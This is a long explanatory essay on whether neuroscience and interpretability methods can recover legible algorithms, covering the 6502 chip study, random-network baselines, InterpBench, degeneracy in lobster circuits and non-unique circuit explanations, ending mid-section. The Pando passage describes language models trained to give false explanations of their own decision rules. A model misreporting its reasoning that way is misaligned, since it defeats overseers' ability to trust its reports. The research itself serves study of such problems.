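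The idea came from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists shooting metal particles at identical radios and recording which damaged parts went with which faults. His test of understanding was whether they could repair a broken one. Brown (2014) tells a similar story in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, where a neuropsychologist examines computers after hammer blows. She correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to display video, but she doesn't know how the computer works.

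Engineers know what a good explanation of a chip looks like. The 6502 reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might tell it to add numbers held in registers, which are small storage locations inside the chip. An adder made of logic gates does this, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this hierarchy, but none of Jonas and Kording's analyses recovered it.

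They first analysed the wiring, using an algorithm they had developed for brains to sort the transistors in one region into types according to their connections. One type stored information in step with the chip's clock, two mostly inverted signals, and another controlled how three registers exchanged data with the rest of the chip. Their earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), had presented these as types a computer architect would recognise, but by 2017 they considered the result "superficially impressive". The groups were real, but nobody could have worked out from them that the chip fetches and executes instructions.

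Next came lesions. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame:

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Breaking a transistor shows which games use it, but not what it does. Even if *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that needs a transistor, the chip's designers can't have put it there for *Donkey Kong*, because the chip came out in 1975, six years before the game. Each transistor does a small part of some general operation, such as addition. Suppose *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three that subtracts in a certain way before its first frame. Breaking a transistor used in that kind of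 subtraction would stop *Donkey Kong* but not the other two. It would also stop any game outside the three that subtracted in the same way.

To plot tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a nerve cell firing, and plotted how often it switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single neat peak. None of the five they showed as examples had a direct role in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arose because the chip was doing different things at different stages of the game.

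They also looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were barely correlated, which suggests the transistors act independently, but a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Brain recordings show the same combination, and neuroscientists often hope to use it to learn how cells interact, but the chip produced it with very simple interactions.

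Jonas and Kording averaged the activity within regions of the chip, much as some brain recordings do, and found rhythms with a brain-like mix of frequencies. These rhythms were functionless by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording then used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. The test correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, a register that holds results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

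Finally, Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. None of their other analyses came as close to finding a variable that an engineer would name. This one still did not show what the chip does with the data it reads. They had also chosen the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable patterns.

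### What a failed search is worth

The chip had a legible design, and the methods missed it even with complete, noise-free data. Failing to find an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that none exists, unless the method usually finds algorithms that are there. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a network has a legible algorithm. A failed search lowers that probability to 9% if the method would find 90% of such algorithms, but only to 47% if it would find 10% of them.

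The study also shows that apparent successes can mislead. Some transistors were tuned to brightness or needed for only one game, and similar findings in a brain would have looked like discoveries.

We can't infer from one chip how often these methods fail in general. The study removes an argument against the optimistic view of neural networks, but it is no evidence that brains or trained networks have clean designs, because the 6502 got its clean design from a small team of engineers.

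Neuroscientists had mixed reactions to the paper, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. At an MIT workshop, some people told Jonas that they had had the same idea years earlier, and others that he was attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador thought the paper expressed what most thoughtful people in the field believed but hadn't said aloud. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a chip's software is separate from its hardware, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". He added that brains change as they learn and have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones.

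Jonas and Kording accept that people should be cautious about generalising from chips to brains, but they think many of the differences make the chip easier to study. The chip has only one kind of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and the simulation allows any experiment.

Sejnowski's point about software matters for artificial networks. The rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the game's code, so nobody could have found them by studying the transistors. A trained network's weights contain what it has learned, so an experiment on the weights at least examines where that learning is stored. Networks are more like brains than chips in this respect. However, Jonas and Kording were trying to explain the processor, not the games, and the processor's design was entirely in the transistors.

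Another objection is that games are poor probes, because starting one uses many of the chip's operations at once. Jonas and Kording agree, and write that if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, the lesions might have picked out the parts responsible for it. Researchers who study language models can come closer to isolating a single operation. For example, the sentences used to study name completion in GPT-2 small all posed the same narrow problem.

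A better sequence of experiments might also have worked. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests controlling the voltages on a single transistor and watching its output, then doing the same with a handful of transistors until the basic logic gates become recognisable. Researchers could then study adders and other modules, and use the wiring diagram to see how they fit together. Benster concedes that this depends on the chip having modules at every level, and that nobody knows whether the brain does. Jonas and Kording note that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contained some, so on this account they lacked a good hypothesis.

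### The fly's compass

Neuroscientists did have a good hypothesis when they studied how a fruit fly keeps track of which way it is facing. Decades earlier, theorists had proposed that a brain could store a direction in a ring attractor, a network in which each neuron stands for one heading and neighbouring headings sit next to each other around a ring. Nearby neurons excite one another, and inhibition across the ring keeps the others quiet, so the only stable pattern is a single "bump" of activity. The bump's position is the stored heading. When the animal turns, other neurons push the bump around the ring by a matching amount. The algorithm fits on one line:

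heading ← heading + turn

Landmarks, when the animal can see any, correct the errors that build up.

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman looked for signs of such a compass in living flies. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes how they held each fly's head still while it walked on a ball floating on air. The fly's steps moved a pattern on the screen around it. Under a microscope, they watched neurons that divide a ring-shaped part of the brain into 16 wedges. At a given heading, a bump of activity covered about five or six wedges. It moved around the ring as the fly turned, even in darkness, and stayed in place when the fly stopped.

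Neurons that track the heading do not necessarily compute it, as the chip's tuned transistors illustrate. In 2017, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues ran a stronger test, using light to switch on neurons elsewhere in the ring and create an artificial bump. The original bump disappeared and the circuit maintained the new one, as expected of a ring attractor, which can hold only one heading at a time. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* identified a pattern of connections that lets neurons signaling a turn move the bump. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, the wiring and activity of the fly's circuit match the theory, but researchers have not yet been able to measure the corresponding connections in mammals.

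Experimenters can also learn more from disrupting a circuit if they already have a hypothesis about how it works. *Coordination through Inhibition* reports that flies had different difficulties in a memory task depending on whether researchers disrupted the part of the circuit that keeps the bump stable or the part that moves it. Someone who didn't know there was a bump would have learned little from either result.

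The description also fits the locust, whose circuit is similar to the fly's but has different connections. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, built computer models of both circuits and found that the locust's can work as a ring attractor too. The fly's circuit responds faster to turns, while the locust's copes better with noise.

The fly compass shows that evolution can produce an algorithm that people can trace through the wiring, even though evolution, like gradient descent, doesn't aim at readability. But it was a favourable case, because the circuit stores a single angle, its neurons form a physical ring, and theorists had described the mechanism before anyone found it. As with modular addition, we can't infer from it how many other circuits are equally simple.

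### When a lesion changes more than its target

Lesions can mislead even when a researcher has a reasonable hypothesis, because damage to one part changes what other parts receive. In 2015 Timothy Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced a brain area called Nif in songbirds, which severely disrupted their songs. This would normally suggest that Nif is necessary for singing, but birds that permanently lost it recovered their songs within days. The team found that silencing Nif had disturbed a second area, which receives input from Nif and controls song. The birds with permanent lesions recovered their songs as activity in this second area returned to normal. The temporary experiment had therefore made Nif look more important than it was. The team found a similar mismatch when they silenced or removed the motor cortex in rats.

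Removing a brain area can also have unexpected effects. Benster describes a study by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues, who used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. Destroying cells in an area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often.

Lesions can mislead even in artificial networks, which don't heal. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a very small network to play *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. When they silenced each neuron in turn, neuron 0 seemed not to matter. But when they cut each connection in turn, the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself, even though silencing the neuron had removed that connection and ten others without harm. Presumably a distorted signal from neuron 0 harms the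 network's play more than no signal at all.

Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed many different combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's average effect on the score across those combinations. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network. This method requires many more experiments than removing neurons one at a time, and trying every combination is impossible in large networks, since even 50 neurons have 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations. Language models add a further complication, because other parts of the model sometimes compensate for an ablated one.

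### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A method can also find something that isn't there. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to depend on the photographs. The analysis had tested thousands of small volumes without correcting for the number of tests. A test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag about 50 in every thousand volumes even when there is no real effect.

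*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where researchers run a full analysis on a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. It gives examples from most of the field's methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, researchers often conclude that the network represents the property.

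The paper tests this inference on BERT, an older language model, by training probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing. The investigators then gave the model new random weights 100 times and trained probes on each version. At no layer did probes on the trained model do significantly better than probes on the random versions. Probes can succeed on a random network because words such as "terrible" indicate the tone of a review, and random layers scramble the information about words without destroying it.

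The paper's remedy is to measure success against random networks instead of against guessing. The resulting p-value, which is small when random networks rarely do as well as the trained one, is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Some findings pass this test. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random versions. Probes that estimated the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, a small model, did fairly well using only the initial encoding of the names, but they did clearly better on the trained model's last layers than on random ones. The comparison can therefore separate what training added from what was already in the input, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the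 trained network.

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each feature and used the description to judge which highlighted words had activated it. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance when the team fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, so the test does not give high scores to everything.

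Features in the random copies tended to respond to one word or a few, which makes them easy to describe. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, and they point to earlier work on chess where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

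These results make a high average score for readable features weak evidence that legible algorithms are the norm. Suppose a method gives a positive result for 90% of the networks that have a readable structure, but also for 80% of those that don't. A positive result would raise a researcher's probability that a network has such a structure from 50% to only 53%. The handmade copies of InceptionV1's curve detectors are much stronger evidence.

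### Networks with a known answer

Random networks show how often a method reports an algorithm that isn't there. To measure how often it misses a real one, researchers need networks whose algorithms they already know. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. Researchers then know exactly which algorithm the network runs, but these networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and none of their features are in superposition. A method that does well on them could still fail on networks trained by gradient descent.

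Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, addressed this by training networks to follow a chosen program. The collection has 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the name-completion circuit from GPT-2 small. The training works as follows:

1. Match each variable in the program to a part of the network, such as an attention head.
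2. Run the program and the network on one input, but replace one variable, and the matching part, with the value it has on a second input.
3. Adjust the network's weights if its output differs from the program's.
4. Make the same kind of replacement in a part that matches nothing in the program, and adjust the weights if the output changes.

The team added step 4. Without it, networks learned to give the right answers partly through components that were supposed to be idle. The weights of the finished networks are distributed much like those of normally trained networks.

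Gupta and colleagues tested five methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests the effect of replacing individual connections, was clearly better than subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. A popular shortcut that estimates those effects from gradients performed poorly, though a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

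Even with planted circuits, the correct answer may not be perfectly known. When the team replaced supposedly idle parts with zeros, the outputs sometimes changed. This might mean that the models also use parts outside the planted circuits, or only that zeros are an unnatural input. The tests also score a method on finding the right components, and someone could locate every component of an algorithm without knowing what it computes, as with the groups of transistors in the 6502.

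Circuit-finding methods need a score for comparing circuits. The usual score measures how close the output stays to the full model's when the signals from everything outside the circuit are replaced. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this score in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in ordinary language models. They altered known circuits without changing their size and checked how well each altered version reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. They then counted how often the worse of two altered circuits got the better score.

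How often the score ranked the worse circuit higher depended heavily on what replaced the signals from outside the circuit. With values taken from other prompts, this happened in 4% to 8% of pairs on the language-model tasks. With zeros, it happened in 53% of pairs on a task that involves comparing years, and the circuits wrongly ranked higher did 26 percentage points worse on average. Among circuits found by ACDC and three other search methods, the score ranked the worse one higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, even with values from other prompts.

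The cause resembles the off-target effects in Otchy's songbirds. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so the score partly measures how well the circuit works on unusual inputs. Geng and colleagues picked 100 persistent errors and corrected 96 by restoring some of the original signals. However, their own standard isn't neutral, because they measured behaviour on new prompts while still replacing outside signals with values from other prompts. The error rates therefore show how often two imperfect measures disagree. Even so, a better search won't help if the right circuit scores too poorly to be accepted.

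InterpBench's networks are tiny, and each does only one thing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted known rules in a real language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They trained 720 versions to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each version followed its own rule, which used between one and four of the ten. Some versions also learned to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

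The test measured whether interpretability tools helped predict a model's decisions. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule based on ten of the model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and a second model applied the rule to new cases. When the models being studied explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave false explanations or none, methods based on gradients, which estimate how much each input affects the decision, raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

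The unsuccessful tools mostly revealed which facts were in the input and what their values were. They did not show which facts the decision depended on. Similarly, the analyses of the chip found the clock and the read-write signal but not how the chip processed information. An automated search that ran 78 further experiments found only small improvements on the gradient methods.

*Pando* tests the tools together with GPT-5.1, which reads their output, so some of the failures may come from GPT-5.1 misreading it, although the team also checked the tools' raw scores. It is also unknown whether the models store their rules as decision trees. But a rule with at most four conditions on any path predicted more than 95% of each model's decisions. If sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing don't help to find a rule that short, their failure to find one in an ordinary language model is weak evidence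 that it has none.

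## Whether one behaviour has one mechanism

A behaviour learned in ordinary training may have no single correct explanation, whereas researchers who plant a rule in a network know what a search should find. Different networks may produce the same behaviour in different ways, one network may contain several parts that can each produce it, and several explanations may fit the same network equally well. Two research groups could therefore reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

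### Degeneracy and redundancy

In 2001 the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. It differs from redundancy, which is the duplication of identical parts. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, gives the example of a boat, which has redundancy if it carries two engines and degeneracy if it carries sails and oars.

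A boat with two identical engines and a boat with sails and oars can both keep moving after one breakdown, but the second is harder to explain. A mechanic who understands one engine also understands the other, but has to learn how sails and oars work separately. Sails and oars also fail in different conditions, since only the sails need wind.

### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

In lobsters and crabs, a small group of neurons drives a rhythm in the stomach muscles. In each cycle of this pyloric rhythm, the pacemaker neurons fire a burst, followed by a neuron called LP and then several called PY. The pacemakers inhibit the other neurons, which fire as they recover. In lobsters, a cycle takes about 1.5 seconds.

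In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how precisely an animal must set its neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) to produce this rhythm. They simulated a simplified circuit with one model neuron for the pacemakers, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. The pacemaker and LP each came in five versions with different electrical properties, and PY came in six. Four of the seven synapses could have any of five strengths, and the other three any of six. The number of possible circuits was therefore:

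(5 × 5 × 6) × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

The team simulated all of them, and about 4 million (20%) produced the three bursts in the right order. A stricter test used recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, were each within two standard deviations of its average in the lobsters. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

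The settings of these circuits varied widely. The circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to maximum strength. Among the circuits that matched a chosen example to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses still covered the whole range.

The settings still mattered, since almost 98% of the combinations failed. The synapse from LP to PY exceeded 3% of the maximum strength in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is weak in real animals too. The successful circuits also tended to have a strong fast synapse from the pacemakers to LP and a strong slow one to PY, a combination that helps LP recover before PY. A person can therefore explain the usual order of the bursts in a sentence, even though no single list of settings describes all the circuits.

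Real circuits also vary, though perhaps less than simplified models, because they have to keep working when hormones and similar chemicals alter their neurons. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) measured three conductances, each indicating how easily a particular current flows through a cell's membrane, in the same identifiable neuron from 22 crab preparations. Each conductance varied about three- or fourfold. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, the length of the rhythm's cycle can differ two- or threefold between lobsters, but the relative timing of the bursts is tightly constrained.

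### Why an average can describe none of them

Scientists often deal with variation by averaging measurements from many animals. Golowasch and colleagues showed how this can go wrong. They used 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances, and 164 of them fired exactly one spike per burst. A model neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

This is because a neuron needs plenty of both sodium and potassium conductance to fire a second spike, so a shortage of either one makes it a one-spike neuron. One of the 164 had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20, and another had 50 and 100. Their average, 225 and 60, is moderate in both. One of the 2,000 neurons had almost those values, and it fired more than one spike per burst. On a graph of the two conductances, the one-spike neurons form an L, and their average lies in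 the space between the arms.

In the same simulations, averaging did work for neurons that fired two or more spikes. But nobody could have predicted the failure from each conductance's average and spread. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several properties in the same animal, because the behaviour depends on how they combine.

### Alike until something goes wrong

Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions can fail differently under stress. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, review experiments that warmed crabs' pyloric circuits. Over a wide range of temperatures, the rhythm sped up but the neurons kept their relative timing. At higher temperatures, the rhythm broke down in different ways in different animals. Eve Marder attributes this to differences that already existed before the warming.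 In a 2018 lecture, *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, she said many of the important properties vary two- to sixfold.

How a circuit fails also depends on the kind of stress. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* compared heat and cold in two other species of crab. Most circuits failed in the same sequence in the cold: the rhythm slowed, one type of neuron (usually LP) dropped out, and then the pacemakers lost their rhythm. In the heat, the circuits failed in too many ways for one description to cover. Injuries can also reveal hidden variation. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* traced differences in how animals coped with the same injury to differences in their synapses.

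Some generalisations hold despite this variety. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* simulated 100 pyloric circuits with similar rhythms and randomly altered their settings. The circuits differed in how much change they could tolerate, but all 100 tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the neurons themselves.

Degeneracy therefore limits what an explanation can predict. An account of the pyloric rhythm could be correct for every healthy crab without predicting how a particular crab's circuit will fail in the heat. Explanations of artificial networks may have the same limitation when inputs are unusual.

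### Different weights for the same function

Artificial networks have a simple source of variation that brains lack, because some changes to their weights cancel out exactly. One example is rescaling the two neurons that compute |x|:

|x| = ReLU(ax)/a + ReLU(−bx)/b, for any positive a and b

We can also swap the two neurons, along with their weights. A layer of six neurons has 720 possible orders, all of which give the same outputs.

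Averaging weights fails here too. Suppose one network's two neurons have input weights of 1 and −1, another's have −1 and 1, and all the output weights are 1. Both networks compute |x| exactly. Averaging their input weights gives 0 for both neurons, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every number.

These symmetries don't threaten the idea of a legible algorithm, because the steps stay the same. A network could also compute |x| by different steps:

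|x| = x + 2 × ReLU(−x)

This version passes x directly to the output and uses a single neuron to correct negative numbers. For x = −0.7, the neuron adds 1.4, giving 0.7. A transformer could do this easily, since its residual stream carries information past each block. The two networks have identical outputs, but ablation can distinguish them. Removing one of the first network's neurons changes its output for positive numbers, while removing the second network's neuron does not. The networks produce the same output by different mechanisms, which is degeneracy in Edelman and Gally's sense, whereas rescaling or swapping neurons only rewrites the same mechanism.

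Some weights may do nothing. If a ReLU neuron's input is never positive, its output is always zero, so changing its output weight has no effect. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call parameters degenerate when they play no part in the computation, and warn that they can hide a network's structure. The paper draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory which suggests that networks tend towards more degenerate solutions and that these may generalise better. If so, a network could look messy because a researcher is trying to interpret weights that don't affect its output.

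### Parts that compensate for one another

One network can also contain several routes to the same output, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated. They named this the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would therefore be an obvious cause of backups.

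Compensation makes ablation a poor measure of what a part normally does. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the right answer's score, and later parts add 1.4 points more than usual when the head is missing. Ablating the head then lowers the score by only 0.6 points, less than a third of what it normally contributes.

In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda ablated single attention heads in several families of language models. They found that self-repair was common but incomplete, and that it varied a good deal between prompts. Some of it came from rescaling, so self-repair is not always a sign of a second mechanism. Before a model makes its prediction, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the stream by 10%, this step enlarges everything that remains by about 11%, including other contributions to the right answer.

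*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the Hydra effect as a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the same result. Removing one of them doesn't change the result, so the usual test, which is to remove a cause and see whether anything changes, wrongly suggests that it played no part. Historians face a similar difficulty in explaining an event when either of two causes would have been enough to bring it about.

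Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative mechanisms within small groups of neurons. The study used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This made three small language models favour the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", for 28 of the 32 questions tested. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

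Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. Changing the *Lion King* answer took as few as four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For 17 of the 28 questions, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower (13 of 15 questions) than when it was higher (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

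These subsets needn't be separate mechanisms, because the neurons' roughly additive effects could explain the pattern on their own. Suppose the right answer leads by 2.5 points and each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1. Any three neurons will then change the answer, and the 12 can be split into four separate trios. If the lead is 6.5 points, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven from the 12 must overlap. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can't conclude that particular neurons are the mechanism just because they change an answer as a group.

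### Counting the explanations of one network

Maxime Méloux and colleagues counted every explanation of a network small enough to allow it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, such as:

- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
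- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The team ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to assign every neuron a logical operation consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for where in the network each might be running. They tested each possible match by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the network responded as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto the network.

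As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Keeping only the simplest explanations did not reliably leave just one.

The totals exaggerate the practical problem. Two circuits count as different even if the only difference is a connection that one of them includes unnecessarily. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, too few to rule out many explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. Language models do far more than four things, which might constrain explanations of them much more tightly. But they are also vastly larger, which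 might allow more explanations, and nobody can count the explanations to find out which effect is larger.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model has several faithful circuits for the same task that share few parts. The proof relies on the huge number of possible circuits, which grows with model size, so it suggests that larger models will continue to have alternative circuits. If a model has 40 parts that each add something to an answer's score, those parts form about a trillion subsets. If the possible scores run from 0 to 100 and differences below 0.01 don't matter, there are only about 10,000 distinguishable scores, so on average more than 100 million subsets share each one. Many circuits will therefore match the full model's score by coincidence. This is a good reason to distrust a circuit supported only by a matching score, but it doesn't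 show that the model has many working mechanisms for the task.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

A researcher who claims that a network runs an algorithm has to say which activations correspond to which of the algorithm's variables. The usual test, which Méloux and colleagues used, is to swap those activations between inputs and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. An algorithm that passes is called a causal abstraction of the network.

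In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this test is uninformative if the mapping between activations and variables can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs it. The most important conditions are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that some pattern of activations in each layer can produce any given output. The network needn't contain the algorithm, because a sufficiently complicated mapping can contain it instead. Such a mapping can use the activations to identify the input, work out what the algorithm would do with it, and choose new activations that lead to that answer.

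The team also showed that this can happen in practice. They used the name-completion task and a simple algorithm that identifies which of two names the sentence repeats and answers with the other. They trained flexible mappings between this algorithm and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The fit was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task.

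Linear mappings, which look for each variable along fixed directions in the activations, were more informative. When Sutter and colleagues allowed no other kind, the fit was nearly perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. The fit improved during training at about the same time as the model's performance. A good linear fit is therefore some evidence that a network has learned the algorithm.

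Researchers don't know in advance how a network stores its variables. If they allow only linear mappings, they may miss an algorithm whose variables take a more complicated form, but allowing complicated mappings may lead them to find an algorithm that isn't there. Testing the mappings on new inputs might help, because the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The mappings in the experiment worked on new sentences, but these were of the same kind as the training sentences. Sentences of a different kind would be a harder test.

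This result is a bigger problem for the optimistic view of neural networks than a failed search for an algorithm would be. A short algorithm that fits a network perfectly is no evidence that the network is legible unless the researcher has limited how the algorithm can be mapped onto the network.

### One algorithm in many forms

Those who expect networks to contain legible algorithms can reply that most of these alternatives differ only in detail. Two people who add numbers on different brands of calculator are using the same arithmetic. On this view, researchers should look for what the different sets of parts have in common, rather than for a unique set.

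*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports this for Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the investigators varied the inputs for a task, their search returned circuits made of different parts, but these circuits were interchangeable. The search had picked different members of a large family of circuits that all did the same thing. The paper uses the term "phantom specialization" for the false appearance that the model has a specialised circuit for each kind of input.

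Researchers still have difficulty finding a level of description at which circuits are both consistent for a given task and specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were consistent, but they looked much the same for unrelated tasks because they mostly contained the same MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were specific to a task but not consistent.

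A more abstract description also predicts less, as with the procedure that the Clock and Pizza networks share. Likewise, the order in which LP and PY recover explains the normal rhythm of the lobster circuits, but not why two crabs' circuits fail differently in the heat. The reply therefore works best for questions about how networks of a certain kind usually do a task, and less well for questions about what one particular network will do on an unusual input.

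### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Another reply is that explanations can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network and judging it by how well it answers a chosen set of questions about what the network would do.

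Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less willing to give up on a true explanation. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is therefore a well-defined question. Their argument is compatible with the XOR results, since two explanations can both score perfectly on a well-defined test, but it gives researchers a reason to make the test harder when that happens. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that causal abstraction is all or nothing, so it can't show that one imperfect explanation is closer to the truth than another. It suggests measuring the distance between an explanation and the network's computation instead.

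The right way to make the test harder depends on why several explanations pass it. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, if the data are too weak to choose between them, researchers should restrict which explanations they will accept, as Sutter and colleagues did with linear mappings. If the network really has several routes to the same output, they should use more targeted interventions, such as ablating a main component and its backup together. The complete explanation then includes all of the routes, so choosing only one would misdescribe the network.

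The practical reply is sound as long as the rival explanations lead to the same answer to the question being asked. A physiologist can use any of Prinz and colleagues' 452,516 circuits to predict the order of the bursts in a healthy lobster. But predicting what will happen to a particular crab's circuit at 31°C requires knowing which of the possible circuits that crab has.

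## Whether single units have single jobs

Any explanation of a circuit has to name its parts, and the easiest parts to describe would be neurons that each do one thing. Elhage and colleagues imagine an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. But many neurons, in both brains and artificial networks, respond to several things. Neuroscientists often argue that brains need these mixed responses to compute, while AI researchers have mostly blamed a shortage of space. The cause affects whether researchers can find a legible algorithm. They can hope to separate features that share a neuron only because space is short, but if the computation needs the mixture, separating it would remove part of the algorithm.

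### Linear and nonlinear mixing

A brain cell has mixed selectivity if it responds to combinations of several variables instead of one. Suppose three cells fire at these rates, in spikes per second, when an animal hears a loud sound, sees a bright light, or both:

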